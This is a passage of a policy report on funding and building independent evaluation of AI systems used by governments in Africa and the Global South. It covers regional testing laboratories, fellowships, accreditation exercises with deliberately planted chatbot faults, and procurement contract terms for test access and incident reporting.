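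The Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH) fund offers up to $1 million to study a tool early in deployment and up to $3 million to measure its effects at scale. EVAH's *Request for Proposals* (2026) requires the lead organisation to be based in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia or South-East Asia, and at least 80% of the money to go to organisations there. If many strong teams apply, Galdon Clavell and Magaard will have good evidence that the skills exist or can develop quickly, but if few do, training will have to come first.

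EVAH already funds some work to hold deployed systems to account, so the claim that nobody is funded to do this is too strong. But EVAH does not make evaluation a condition of deployment. Teams volunteer their tools, and the organisation that runs a tool can be part of the team that evaluates it. The first call also excludes tools aimed directly at patients, so a service such as PROMPTS would probably not qualify, even though a patient may have nobody beside her to notice a dangerous answer.

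### The Anthropic and Gates Foundation partnership

In May 2026, Anthropic and the Gates Foundation committed $200 million over four years to programmes in health, life sciences, education and economic mobility. Anthropic says the total includes grants, technical support and credits for using its Claude models, but does not say how much is cash. The largest part will go to health in low- and middle-income countries. The partners plan to work with health ministries to detect outbreaks, manage medical supplies and decide where to send staff. They also plan to support patients and frontline health workers.

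Galdon Clavell and Magaard welcome the money, especially while open alternatives remain weaker, but worry about dependence on one company. Many public services could end up relying on Claude while Anthropic writes the tests used to evaluate it. The subsidised access will eventually end, and because Claude is a closed model, a ministry could not then keep its own copy running. Kenya, which signed a separate declaration with Anthropic in September, could face this problem in several services at once.

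Some of the partnership's plans would reduce the risk. Anthropic promises to release education and agriculture benchmarks and data on local crops as public goods, which other developers and evaluators could use. But a public test can still miss a failure that matters locally if the company being tested chose the questions. Anthropic's announcement does not require independent evaluation of the services it will support.

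The Gates Foundation is not tied to one supplier, since it also has a $50 million agreement with OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Gates Foundation are betting $200 million*. That helps the foundation more than it helps a clinic whose software works only with Claude. Each funded project could reduce its dependence by keeping its test questions and patient records in a format other models can use, and by trying an open-weight replacement before the credits run out.

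The foundation also helps fund EVAH, so it could apply the same standards to both programmes. It could require an independent evaluation, with a guaranteed right to publish, before any health service built under the partnership expands nationally.

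## Readiness assessments and the new AI institutes in Namibia and Eswatini

Many governments begin with a readiness assessment, which reviews the country's laws, skills and institutions for AI, well before they audit individual AI systems. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has a standard method for these assessments. Namibia used it in 2025 and opened a national AI institute a year later.

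### UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology

The method grew out of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's 193 member states approved in November 2021, according to UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025). The method covers five areas, shown here with examples from Namibia.

| Area | Example from Namibia's assessment |
|---|---|
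| Law and regulation | No rules specific to AI, including for government purchases |
| Society and culture | Low public awareness of AI |
| Science and education | Too little AI expertise, including among policymakers |
| Economy | Possible uses in health care, farming and mining |
| Technical infrastructure | Just over a third of schools had no internet connection in 2023 |

The Namibian Broadcasting Corporation reported that the main legal findings included a lack of rules on purchases. This gap matters a great deal for oversight because a ministry can use the purchase contract to secure access for testing.

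UNESCO works with a different mix of partners in each country. In Chile, it spent about a year on the assessment with the government and a consultancy, as part of a project with an American foundation. In Namibia, researchers at the National Commission on Research, Science and Technology (NCRST) compiled the report, according to Links in *Nam's AI Readiness Still Far*. Japan's government supported the work (TechAfrica News' *Namibia Unveils Landmark AI Readiness Assessment Report* (2025)). Namibia's report is therefore closer to a guided self-assessment than to the Joint External Evaluation, its counterpart in health, in which foreign reviewers have to agree to every score.

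The assessment produces a public report that describes the gaps and recommends how to close them. Chile's report includes advice on updating its national AI policy. Jamaica's assessment found strong data protection laws but recommended better research and infrastructure, according to the Office of the Prime Minister of Jamaica's *UNESCO Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report for Jamaica*. In Namibia, a national strategy and an advisory council were supposed to follow (Gaiseb, in *Namibia assesses AI readiness*).

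The number of countries that had finished an assessment by late 2026 is uncertain. When UNESCO launched Chile's report, it mentioned work in more than fifty countries, but that figure is now old and includes countries that had only started.

Readiness assessments examine a country without testing any AI systems. An assessor can find that a health ministry has no rules for buying chatbots, but not that the chatbot in its clinics gives dangerous advice about bleeding. Van der Walt notes in *Namibia lacks policy, infrastructure to be AI-ready* that Namibia's report recommends rigorous testing of AI used in critical infrastructure. Someone other than the assessors would have to do this testing.

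### Namibia's National Artificial Intelligence Institute

The NCRST opened the institute on 23 September 2026, according to *Namibia Opens National AI Institute Built Around Four Gaps* (Whitehead, 2026). The four gaps came from the national assessment, which used UNESCO's method. Peters, Hamukoshi and Van Rooyen (2026), who all work at the NCRST, confirm this in *Building artificial intelligence readiness through coordination and collaboration*.

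The four gaps are most likely the ones that van der Walt lists as Namibia's persistent challenges:

- the absence of a formal regulatory framework for AI
- limited expertise
- weak infrastructure
- low public awareness

Peters and colleagues list nearly the same gaps but add a lack of well-prepared data. Neither list includes a lack of testing, although a testing unit would need the missing expertise and data.

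A government task force had recommended an institute in 2022, before the assessment, with a remit to oversee AI projects, encourage the use of AI, support new businesses and recruit specialists. By 2025 the plan was for an institute that would coordinate research, foster innovation and guide ethical use, according to Informanté. Both versions combine promoting AI with supervising it. An institute may find it awkward to report that a chatbot is unsafe after persuading a ministry to adopt it.

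The NCRST has similar conflicts. It helped write the assessment that recommended the institute, which it now runs. It also funds AI research, including projects on detecting disease early, so the institute could end up judging tools that the NCRST paid for. But the NCRST already regulates biosafety and biotechnology in Namibia, which should give it some experience of supervising risky technology.

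The institute's budget, staff numbers and powers are unconfirmed. Peters and colleagues, writing before it opened, give no budget or staffing figures and mention no power to test models or demand access to them. They present the NCRST's research grants as evidence of Namibia's commitment to AI, but one of the large grants they cite is for processing and selling indigenous foods. The grants are therefore a poor guide to what the institute can spend on AI, let alone on testing models.

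Staffing may be the harder problem. The Namibia University of Science and Technology has started the country's first bachelor's degree in AI, with help from the central bank, but new graduates will need practice before they can lead an evaluation. In early 2026, Namibia still had to secure computing power, though this need not delay the first tests of small open-weight models.

Even a well-staffed institute would need to know whose systems it may examine. *African Strategies for Tapping into Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, describes unclear mandates and overlapping responsibilities in Namibia. The information ministry carries out digital policy, the education ministry is responsible for innovation, and the prime minister's office manages the government's own technology and data. The NCRST's legal mandate is to coordinate and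 supervise research, science and technology. It is unclear whether this covers a chatbot that a health ministry has bought, or who could order the ministry to switch it off.

### Eswatini's AI Safety and Standards Centre

Eswatini put its national standards body in charge of its AI centre instead of a research commission. On 27 October 2026 the Eswatini Standards Authority (ESWASA) and the organisation AICE Africa launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence in Mbabane. allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026) reports that ESWASA will lead the centre and contribute knowledge of standards, while AICE Africa will provide expertise in AI governance, technical work and training. Omelo's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* reports that one aim is to reduce Africa's dependence on assessments by outsiders.

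The centre's plans are closer to testing than anything published about Namibia's institute. They include a proposed laboratory that would assess AI systems against international standards and take account of African languages, data, infrastructure and social conditions. The partners are also considering certification, but say it will depend on validated methods, qualified staff and suitable accreditation. This caution is sensible, because a certificate based on an untested method could give a ministry false confidence.

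For now the centre is concentrating on ESWASA itself. It is developing EswasaOne, an AI platform that will help staff manage certification and inspections and let people ask questions about standards. Training for auditors and regulators is supposed to come next, followed by services for industry and a regional summit in July 2027.

EswasaOne would be a good first system to test because ESWASA is responsible for the problem the system is meant to solve, knows what a correct answer about a standard looks like, and needs nobody's permission to test it. But AICE Africa is responsible for the centre's technical work, so an outsider should run the test or at least check it.

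The choice of standards is a weakness. The centre plans to use ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing AI risks. Neither measures how often a chatbot gives a dangerous answer. As with the star ratings of African medical laboratories, good procedures do not guarantee correct results. Eswatini's laboratory would need its own test questions, in siSwati as well as English, before a ministry could learn much about safety from its findings.

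### The case for a continental institute

Small countries may struggle to pay an evaluation team or keep it busy. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposes a five-point plan that includes an African AI Safety Institute, tests in more than 25 African languages, an early-warning system and a yearly forum under the African Union.

They argue that other countries have largely shaped the AI safety debate without Africa, although some of the risks are more severe for African societies. Only 26.8% of the states they measured had done anything concrete about the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Africa also has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, which makes it hard for African groups to run complex automated evaluations of the most advanced models.

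The argument about computing power applies to those models much more than to a small model for text messages. The argument about languages is stronger, because people in several countries speak Kiswahili, and it makes little sense for each country to pay midwives and native speakers to write the same questions.

A continental body might also be more independent. Segun and colleagues describe activists' concerns about facial recognition in Uganda, where police said the technology had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects. A national institute that answered to the same government would be in a difficult position examining that system. An institute under the African Union would be further from the police, though it would still answer to member governments and probably could not force any of them to let it inspect a system.

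The agenda could be too broad. The paper lists job losses, election disinformation, water use and electronic waste among the risks of AI. All of these deserve attention, but an institute responsible for all of them could easily spend its first years on reports and meetings, so it would need a protected budget for testing.

The paper also says that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute. That now looks out of date, because Adan and colleagues (two of whom also worked on this paper) have since written that Kenya's institute has a permanent team.

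### Ramaphosa's BRICS proposal

In September 2026, South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, proposed that BRICS create an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI. BRICS is a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Ramaphosa Proposes BRICS Mechanism for Independent Scientific Evaluation of AI* that Ramaphosa cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

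A BRICS testing mechanism is worth considering because no BRICS country belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are mostly rich countries allied with the United States. China also produces the most capable open-weight models. A BRICS mechanism could bring Chinese developers and the governments that use their models into the same tests, and India could contribute its experience of evaluation in many languages.

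Independence would be difficult, however, because China would be both a leading member and the home of many of the companies under evaluation. It might resist publishing a result that embarrassed one of them. The United States has the same conflict in the existing network, which published its reports on languages without identifying which model had which score. A BRICS mechanism would be more credible if its members agreed before the first test to publish the results with the models' names.

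### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

Researchers and civil-society groups have started a network that does not depend on government agreement. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) describes its launch on 20 February 2026 at an AI summit in India. The network's founders include Digital Futures Lab, the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance and ITS Rio in Brazil. Urvashi Aneja, who runs Digital Futures Lab, argued that many countries in the Global South are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon, and that local organisations can find risks that laboratory tests miss.

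Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of a pregnant woman whose waters break. She needs medical help, but in some local languages the phrase for this translates literally as "thrown away water", and a model that took it literally could miss an emergency. A tester who knows only the English phrase would probably never think to include the local one in a test.

The network planned five projects for its first year:

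- multilingual benchmarks
- a classification of harms related to gender
- guidance on government purchases of AI
- better evaluation methods, starting with effects on jobs
- an evaluation of how well language models serve doctors and other health workers

The health project is the closest to what a ministry needs before launching a service. The purchasing guidance could have a wider effect by helping governments such as Namibia's write testing into contracts. However, the network has no authority to make anyone use its work. Amir Banifatemi, who is responsible for AI ethics and safety at the technology company Cognizant, told the meeting that "there is no penalty of not being safe".

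Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras warned that several similar networks were starting at once and should coordinate. They will probably compete for the same few specialists, such as midwives who can judge a model's answers in Chichewa.

### What has opened and what has money

The five initiatives are at very different stages. In this table, "unconfirmed" means no amount has been confirmed, so a plan marked this way may still have funding.

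| Initiative | What exists | What remains a plan | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namibia's institute | Open since September 2026 | Any role in testing models | Unconfirmed |
| Eswatini's centre | Launched in October 2026, with an internal platform in development | Testing laboratory and certification | Unconfirmed |
| African AI Safety Institute | A proposal by researchers | The institute | Unconfirmed |
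| BRICS mechanism | A proposal by one member's president | The mechanism | Unconfirmed |
| Global South network | Launched in February 2026 by existing organisations | Results from the five projects | Companies including Microsoft promised support, amounts unconfirmed |

Company support could be useful, but Microsoft sells AI systems to governments, so the network should disclose any money it receives from the company.

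### Whether strategies delay testing

Lameck Amugongo, an AI specialist based in Europe, thinks Namibia has had enough assessments. In *AI is more than a readiness assessment report* (Amugongo, 2025), he complains that the UNESCO report mostly repeats the task force's 2022 recommendations. In another version of the article, published in The Namibian as *Why Namibia's AI future won't be found in a report*, he proposes spending the money on skills instead, for example by equipping 14 rural schools a year with electricity and computer laboratories. He supports a national institute only if a real technical expert leads it.

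Evidence from other African countries gives his view some support. Zambia, Egypt, Lesotho and Kenya all published AI strategies within the same six months, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *African countries are racing to create AI strategies*. Published tests of the AI systems that African governments use are far rarer. Strategies cost less than tests, and they don't carry the political risk of revealing that a public service is dangerous and embarrassing the minister.

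The school computer laboratories that Amugongo proposes instead may well be a better use of money than another report, but they would not lead to tests soon either, because they would take many years to produce an evaluator. His comparison with OpenAI, which built ChatGPT without a readiness assessment, is a poor one for a public body, because a regulator has to be able to make other organisations cooperate, while a company can build a product without that power.

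Namibia's education minister, Sanet Steenkamp, argued the opposite at the report's launch. She said that Namibia cannot coordinate or govern AI properly without a national strategy, and that without specific rules it risks unchecked experiments that harm vulnerable people (Shalihaxwe, in *AI readiness stalled by policy shortfall*). The obstacles that Amnesty International faced in India and journalists faced in Kenya support the point about legal authority.

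However, that authority comes from a law, a government order or a contract, not from a strategy alone. Namibia's data protection bill dates from 2023, and the NCRST still listed completing the legislation among its tasks in early 2026, so an institute that waited for every law and policy could wait for years.

Much of the work does not need a mandate. Namibia's institute could already question an open-weight model in Oshiwambo and publish the answers, using a few native speakers, an engineer and a rented server. It would need a ministry's agreement to test a fine-tuned version or read records of real conversations. If the ministry refused, it would need legal powers. A published list of dangerous answers from the public model would give officials a much better reason to grant those powers than a second readiness assessment would.

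## Which forms of assistance could be carried over to AI oversight

The health programmes that lasted longest had a local owner with a reason to keep paying. The table compares the health and AI cases by what outsiders supplied, who was in charge, who paid afterwards and what was measured.

| Case | What outsiders supplied | Who controlled it | Who paid afterwards | What people measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
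| Joint External Evaluation | Scores and a list of gaps | WHO wrote the tool; governments chose to take part | Governments and donors, where anyone funded the plan | Mostly whether systems and plans existed |
| Global Health Security Agenda | Money, staff and advice | Mainly the US government | Often nobody, when the US froze payments | Scores and completed activities |
| High-containment laboratories | Buildings and equipment | The Pentagon, until the handover | Georgia and Kazakhstan | Tests done, but not threats prevented |
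| Stepwise accreditation | Workshops, mentors and audits | ASLM, the CDC and health ministries | Hospitals, partly from fees | Audit scores, and sometimes correct results |
| Field epidemiology training | Courses and mentors | Health ministries and the CDC | Ministries, for graduates who stayed | People trained and, later, speed of response |
| Joint AI tests | Software, model runs and scoring rules | The leading institutes | Unclear for Kenya, which has no documented computing power | How often models gave acceptable answers |
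| Audits of deployed AI | One-off examinations | Whoever commissioned them | No funder had to pay again | Errors and bias, but rarely repairs |
| Readiness assessments | A method and a report | UNESCO and national bodies | Governments, with budgets unconfirmed | Laws, skills and institutions |

Georgia and Kazakhstan wanted their laboratories and could afford them, and Mbagathi Hospital's laboratory could charge for tests. These cases don't prove that local ownership explains the outcomes, because the countries differ too much. But they suggest asking, before a project starts, who will want it enough to pay for its fifth year.

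Most of the programmes measured things that were easy to count. Proficiency testing and the 7-1-7 target are exceptions, and AI testing could copy both cheaply.

### Missing demand, control or institutions

Galdon Clavell and Magaard think the main gap is funded demand. They estimate that funders spend $350 million to $600 million a year on AI for development, most of it through about a dozen institutions. Setting aside 2% of the total for independent evaluation would provide $7 million to $12 million a year. The World Bank already requires borrowers to assess the environmental and social risks of projects, but its rules for these assessments do not mention AI. Adding AI to those rules would be simpler than creating a new requirement.

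Adan and colleagues emphasise control. They checked eight evaluations that had an African evaluator against AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent testing, such as sufficient access, time and freedom to report. None of the eight documented meeting every condition, but few academic evaluations anywhere would, so this is weak evidence of a specifically African problem. A more specific finding is that none of the five African benchmarking projects had documented access to a model before its release, so their results came too late to influence the developer's decision to release it.

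A third explanation is that no institution has the duty and the power to act. Rich countries have this problem too. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) cites OECD figures showing that 83% of member countries have a body responsible for AI in government, but only 39% require a risk assessment before deployment.

The cases support all three explanations at different stages. A funder paid for the audit of the child-welfare model, but the commissioning institutions never published it. The African hospitals in the ultrasound study could have afforded the graphics card, but they did not control the research. In Kenya, the health insurance authority paid for an evaluation that found the premiums unfair to the poor, but launched the system anyway. More money or better access would not have stopped that launch without someone who had the power to delay it.

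A donor can pay for an audit of an AI model, but the country needs control over the questions, the model and the scoring to repeat the audit, and it needs legal authority to act on the results. If the donor provides only money, the audit report will probably go unused.

### The Partnership on AI's proposals

The broadest plan comes from Dias, in *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a February 2026 brief for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and campaigners. Dias interviewed 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa. The brief recommends that governments:

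- decide which AI risks matter most in their country
- choose suitable tests and audits
- build skills and infrastructure, and find money for them
- set rules or standards for testing
- cooperate with other countries

The brief also proposes a global network in which governments, developers and independent testers would share methods. Dias rightly recommends testing whole applications, because developers in poorer countries often build on open models made elsewhere. The brief is also realistic about political pressure. The European Union's AI rules led to tariff threats, and a country that depends on foreign aid could not easily withstand similar threats.

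The plan is less useful for deciding where to start, because it gives prices for computing power but not for the five strategies, and a small ministry could not do everything on the list. It suggests that countries short of resources prioritise checks on how organisations manage AI, alongside tests of critical uses such as health care. These checks have the same weakness as the standards that Eswatini's centre chose, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard call the main standard, ISO/IEC 42001, "a low bar". Galdon Clavell also advised the Partnership on AI on the brief, so any agreement between the two proposals is not fully independent.

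Dias does not propose the kind of peer review used in health security, aviation or nuclear safety. Galdon Clavell and Magaard borrow more from public health. They want a continuous record of what AI systems do to people, similar to the Demographic and Health Surveys, which cover about 90 countries. The US aid agency USAID had funded those surveys since 1984 but no longer exists, which shows the danger of relying on one donor.

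### What five forms of help might cost

The estimates below are in hours, like those for the invented health ministry, and assume a 40-hour week and a 1,600-hour working year. They are planning assumptions and exclude travel, machines and office costs.

| Form of help | Main task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Governing | Five reviewers for two weeks | 400 |
| Pooled grant | Auditing, red-teaming and governing | A five-person unit for one year | 8,000 |
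| Regional laboratory | Auditing and red-teaming | One test of a service used in six countries | 1,842 |
| Accreditation with planted faults | Auditing and red-teaming | Three organisers for four weeks; 20 teams of two for two weeks | 3,680 |
| Fellowship | Auditing and governing | Ten fellows for two years, each with a mentor for four hours a week | 35,200 |

The fellowship looks expensive because it includes two years of full-time work by ten people, who would spend most of that time testing systems for their ministries.

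### Peer review of testing units

The Joint External Evaluation assesses how well countries can handle health emergencies. In an AI version, evaluators from other countries would review how a government finds and handles faults in its AI systems. This would be more useful for improving governance than for auditing a particular chatbot. Copying the health version closely would be a mistake, because it too often gave high scores to emergency systems that did not work in practice.

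Reviewers could run an exercise in which they tell a health ministry that its chatbot advised a bleeding woman to rest at home, then time how long officials take to confirm the fault, warn clinics and switch the service off. A target like 7-1-7 would make the results comparable between countries. Most of the exercise can be done remotely, so a government could repeat it every year at little cost. A procedure for switching off a dangerous service also stays useful for longer than a score for a particular model, which would be out of date within months.

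No treaty lists the capacities to review, so a reviewer from a country that sells AI models might prefer a list that suits that country's companies. Governments with the most to hide could also refuse to take part. Galdon Clavell and Magaard suggest that UNESCO add an audit of a deployed system to the follow-up on its readiness assessments. This is probably the easiest place to start, because many governments have already agreed to an assessment.

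### Pooled grants with a government share

A pooled fund for AI oversight could pay for outside audits, native speakers and computing power, while each government paid its own testers' salaries from the first year. In Sierra Leone, funders mostly chose the cheaper activities and left the larger costs unfunded. Requiring the government to pay salaries would show early whether the finance ministry intended to keep the unit.

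Pooled funding for AI evaluation already exists on a small scale. According to Devex, the three foundations behind the Evidence for AI in Health fund contribute equal shares. The UN is also planning a Global Fund for AI, which would help every country reach a minimum level of skills, computing power, data and models. Dias argues that testing should be a central purpose of the fund. *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme are starting another large initiative in five countries. Either the Global Fund or this initiative could reserve a fixed share of its funding for independent tests.

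The funding need not be large. Dias lists 2025 budgets for national AI safety institutes ranging from $36.5 million in Canada to $82 million in the United States. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the average at $10 million, perhaps because they count different institutes or years. A unit that tests health chatbots and welfare systems, and leaves the most advanced models to others, should cost much less than any of these figures. Five people spending half their time on tests of about 507 hours each could together complete nearly eight a year.

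A government could cheat by counting staff it already employs, as the Pandemic Fund's rules may allow. A very poor country might be unable to promise the salaries. The fund could require new posts and ask poorer countries to take over the cost gradually.

### A shared regional laboratory

Several countries could share a team of engineers and red-teamers, because the team can test software remotely and send the results to a neighbouring country the same day. The saving depends on how much of the work each country must still do itself. Suppose six countries use the same pregnancy service. Testing it separately would take them 3,042 hours in total. If a regional team did the engineering and red-teaming once, and each country still wrote its own questions, scored the answers and reported the results, the total would fall by 39% to 1,842 hours.

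The saving would be smaller if each country had changed the application, because somebody would have to attack each version separately. It would be larger if countries could share questions, as some Kiswahili-speaking countries might, although each country would still need to check the questions against its own dialects and medical guidelines.

Many of the practitioners Dias interviewed saw a lack of computing power as a major obstacle, and it is one for large comparisons. Stanford University's HELM project used 12.2 billion tokens to test 30 models, along with about 19,500 hours on graphics processors and $38,001 in fees for closed models. The invented ministry's 20 runs need only 12 million tokens, about a thousandth as many. Even at the top price Dias gives for graphics processors on Google's cloud, about $64,000 a month, the ministry's 67 hours would cost about $5,900 if it could rent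 by the hour. A regional laboratory should therefore hire engineers before it buys many processors.

Data protection law could be a bigger obstacle than hardware. Kenyan law and other countries' rules on keeping data within their borders forced AICE Africa, the organisation responsible for the technical work at Eswatini's AI centre, to use costly methods to test AI without moving personal data. A regional laboratory could send its test software to each ministry and collect only the scores. Each country would also get practice in running models, which Kenya apparently did not get from the joint tests.

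The laboratory could still end up serving its host country first. To reduce this risk, member governments could write the remedies that Adan and colleagues propose for joint testing into the agreement that creates the laboratory. These remedies include a participant's right to reuse tests it helped build. The agreement could also guarantee each country a set number of tests.

### Accreditation with planted faults

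A testing team can have excellent procedures and still miss a dangerous answer. Proficiency testing is the best way to find such teams, and it should be easier with software than with blood samples. An organiser would build a chatbot on an open-weight model and plant faults in it. The chatbot might give the wrong dose when a question mixes English and Kiswahili, use an outdated guideline on eclampsia, or reveal another patient's messages when a user types a certain phrase. Every team would test identical copies and report what it found. The organiser should also include copies with no planted faults, to identify teams that report problems in everything they test.

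Grades would let weak teams make visible progress, as SLIPTA's stars do for laboratories:

| Grade | What the team has to do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Run a supplied test and reproduce a known result |
| 2 | Find most of the planted faults in a model, with few false alarms |
| 3 | Find faults in a whole application, including its search and filters |
| 4 | Do this in a local language with its own questions, and explain the faults so that engineers can fix them |

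Testing a team on more faults gives a more precise estimate of its detection rate. If a team finds eight out of ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 94%, which is too wide to separate a mediocre team from an excellent one. If it finds 32 out of 40, the interval narrows to about 65% to 90%. Even this interval assumes that the faults are independent, but a team that misses one fault in the guideline search may well miss every fault there.

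Making the faulty systems takes 480 hours in the estimate above, or 24 hours for each of the 20 teams. Adding more teams would take the organiser little extra work, because the same files can be copied for each one. But teams could easily share the answers, so the organiser would need new faults for every round. New models would also require new exercises, or teams would be practising on systems that are no longer used.

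Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so a good grade would not guarantee a good audit. Organisers could reduce this risk by copying faults from real incidents. Dias also warns that demanding professional standards can push local testers out of business. A regional accreditation body could keep fees low and judge teams by what they find, whatever their formal qualifications. Grades should expire after a year, because laboratories in Rwanda lost part of their gains when outside checks stopped.

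### Fellowships in ministries

A fellowship modelled on field epidemiology training would place testers in ministries that use AI. Fellows would spend about a quarter of their time on courses and the rest on the ministry's systems, with an experienced tester reviewing their work remotely. By the end, each could have audited a service, tested several updates and helped write a contract.

Dias describes a programme by the organisation AI Safety Asia that gave Indonesian officials two or four days of training, depending on their level. A course this short can teach officials what to ask a supplier, but not how to audit a chatbot. Donors should report short courses separately from the longer training that testers need, so that officials who attended a short course are not counted as testers.

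Keeping the fellows could be harder than keeping epidemiologists, because an AI company abroad can hire a good tester in Lilongwe without asking them to move. Ministries should therefore create permanent posts before the training starts. Even then, a government salary may not compete, and some graduates will leave. A graduate who joins a local testing firm may still be useful to the country, but one who joins the ministry's main supplier takes along inside knowledge of the ministry's tests.

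Fellows also need a small budget they can spend quickly to hire native speakers and clinicians and to rent servers. Nigeria's trained investigators apparently responded faster once a fund could pay for their travel. The best measure of the fellowship would be how quickly ministries with fellows find and fix faults, compared with similar ministries still waiting for a fellow.

### Offers from the UN, China, the United States and companies

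The UN's scientific panel on AI supports much of this approach. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises the panel's November 2026 advice, which includes writing tests with native speakers. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the panel thinks countries can adapt open-weight models at modest cost, using rented computing power and local data. The panel found that data is the most reusable investment but now gets the least money. For example, a country can use the same local-language test questions on every model it considers.

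So far, the UN has offered more proposals than funding. On 23 November 2026, Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processors. The summit's final statement urged others to invest. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks that includes independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Xinhua's Chinese-language report adds that he wants countries to be better able to test whether AI works safely in local conditions. But allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes that Guterres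 leaves office at the end of December, so others will have to negotiate the framework.

A capacity-building network linked to the UN could organise some of the help. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* lists 14 countries that have nominated institutions to it, including China, Ethiopia, Guinea, India, Kenya, Rwanda and Senegal. Unlike the existing testing network, this network includes China and several African countries.

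China is also building its own channels for assistance. It launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). *South Africa and China Plan AI Talent Centre* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a planned centre that would build AI skills and strengthen ties with Chinese institutions. Such training could be very useful to governments that run Chinese open-weight models. Its value for oversight would depend on whether trainees learned to find faults in those models and could publish what they found.

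In March 2024, the United States led a UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that more than 120 countries co-sponsored. But it helped lead only the first of the national institutes' joint tests and did not take part in the third. A partner that depended on American staff or computing power could have lost both at short notice, just as health ministries lost American support in 2025.

Companies can often provide help faster than governments. Dias reports that Google invested $1 billion over five years in Africa's digital economy, including training and research centres. But a supplier has little reason to train people to reject its products. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Financing the AI Triad* also finds that large public and private pledges could deepen inequality instead of building lasting domestic capacity if their governance is unclear and they are poorly coordinated.

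A small country can accept training from both China and the United States, as well as from companies, if it keeps its own test questions and is allowed to test the donors' models and publish the results. Rivalry between donors gives it some bargaining power, but donors may also pay for tests mainly to embarrass one another. The findings would be more credible if the country disclosed who paid and asked testers from another country to repeat any surprising result.

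### Contract terms for a government with five staff

A government can start without a new institute by setting rules for the AI systems it buys. It usually has the most leverage just before it buys or renews a system, when the supplier wants the contract. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that purchasing rules survive changes of government better than separate AI laws. Such rules would probably also provoke less diplomatic pressure, because they apply only to companies that want to sell to the government.

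Citizen Digital's *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them* reports the UN panel's finding that government experts mostly receive the test data developers choose to share. Four terms would improve a ministry's position, and the time limits in them are suggestions.

| Term | What the supplier would agree to |
|---|---|
| Right to test | Give the ministry and its chosen testers access to the whole application, including its instructions and filters. If the supplier has fine-tuned an open-weight model, provide those weights for testing. |
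| Version notice | Give 30 days' notice and test access before changing the model, instructions, guidelines or filters. Install urgent security fixes at once, but report them within a day. |
| Incident reports | Report a dangerous answer, data leak or failed handover within 24 hours of confirming it. Send a list of near misses every month. |
| Publication | Accept that the ministry may publish a summary 30 days after sharing its findings. Correct factual errors, but have no power to block publication. |

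Thirty days is too short for one person to run a first test but should be enough to repeat an existing one. The reporting deadline resembles the one for disease outbreaks, but a contract can include a penalty for missing it. A ministry could hold back part of each payment until the supplier has provided test access and incident reports.

The five staff could begin by asking every ministry which AI systems it uses, who supplies them and when the contracts end. One person with purchasing experience could then add the terms to the next contract due for renewal. An engineer and a health specialist could test the system most likely to hurt someone, with paid help from clinicians and native speakers. The other two could handle complaints and incident reports, and follow up until the supplier fixed each fault. This would leave many systems untested in the first year, so the unit should publish the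 full list and mark those nobody has checked.

Suppliers may refuse these terms, especially if they depend on a larger company's closed model. A local firm cannot promise access that the developer has not given it, so it would need matching terms in its own contract with the developer. If the developer will not agree, the ministry could ask for a model version that stays fixed for the length of the contract and the right to take its records elsewhere. Small countries could also negotiate together for identical terms, which would make a refusal more expensive for the company.

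Non-profits provide some important services, such as PROMPTS, and the state may have no purchase contract with them. If it has none, it can put the same four terms in the agreement that lets a service enrol patients at public clinics.
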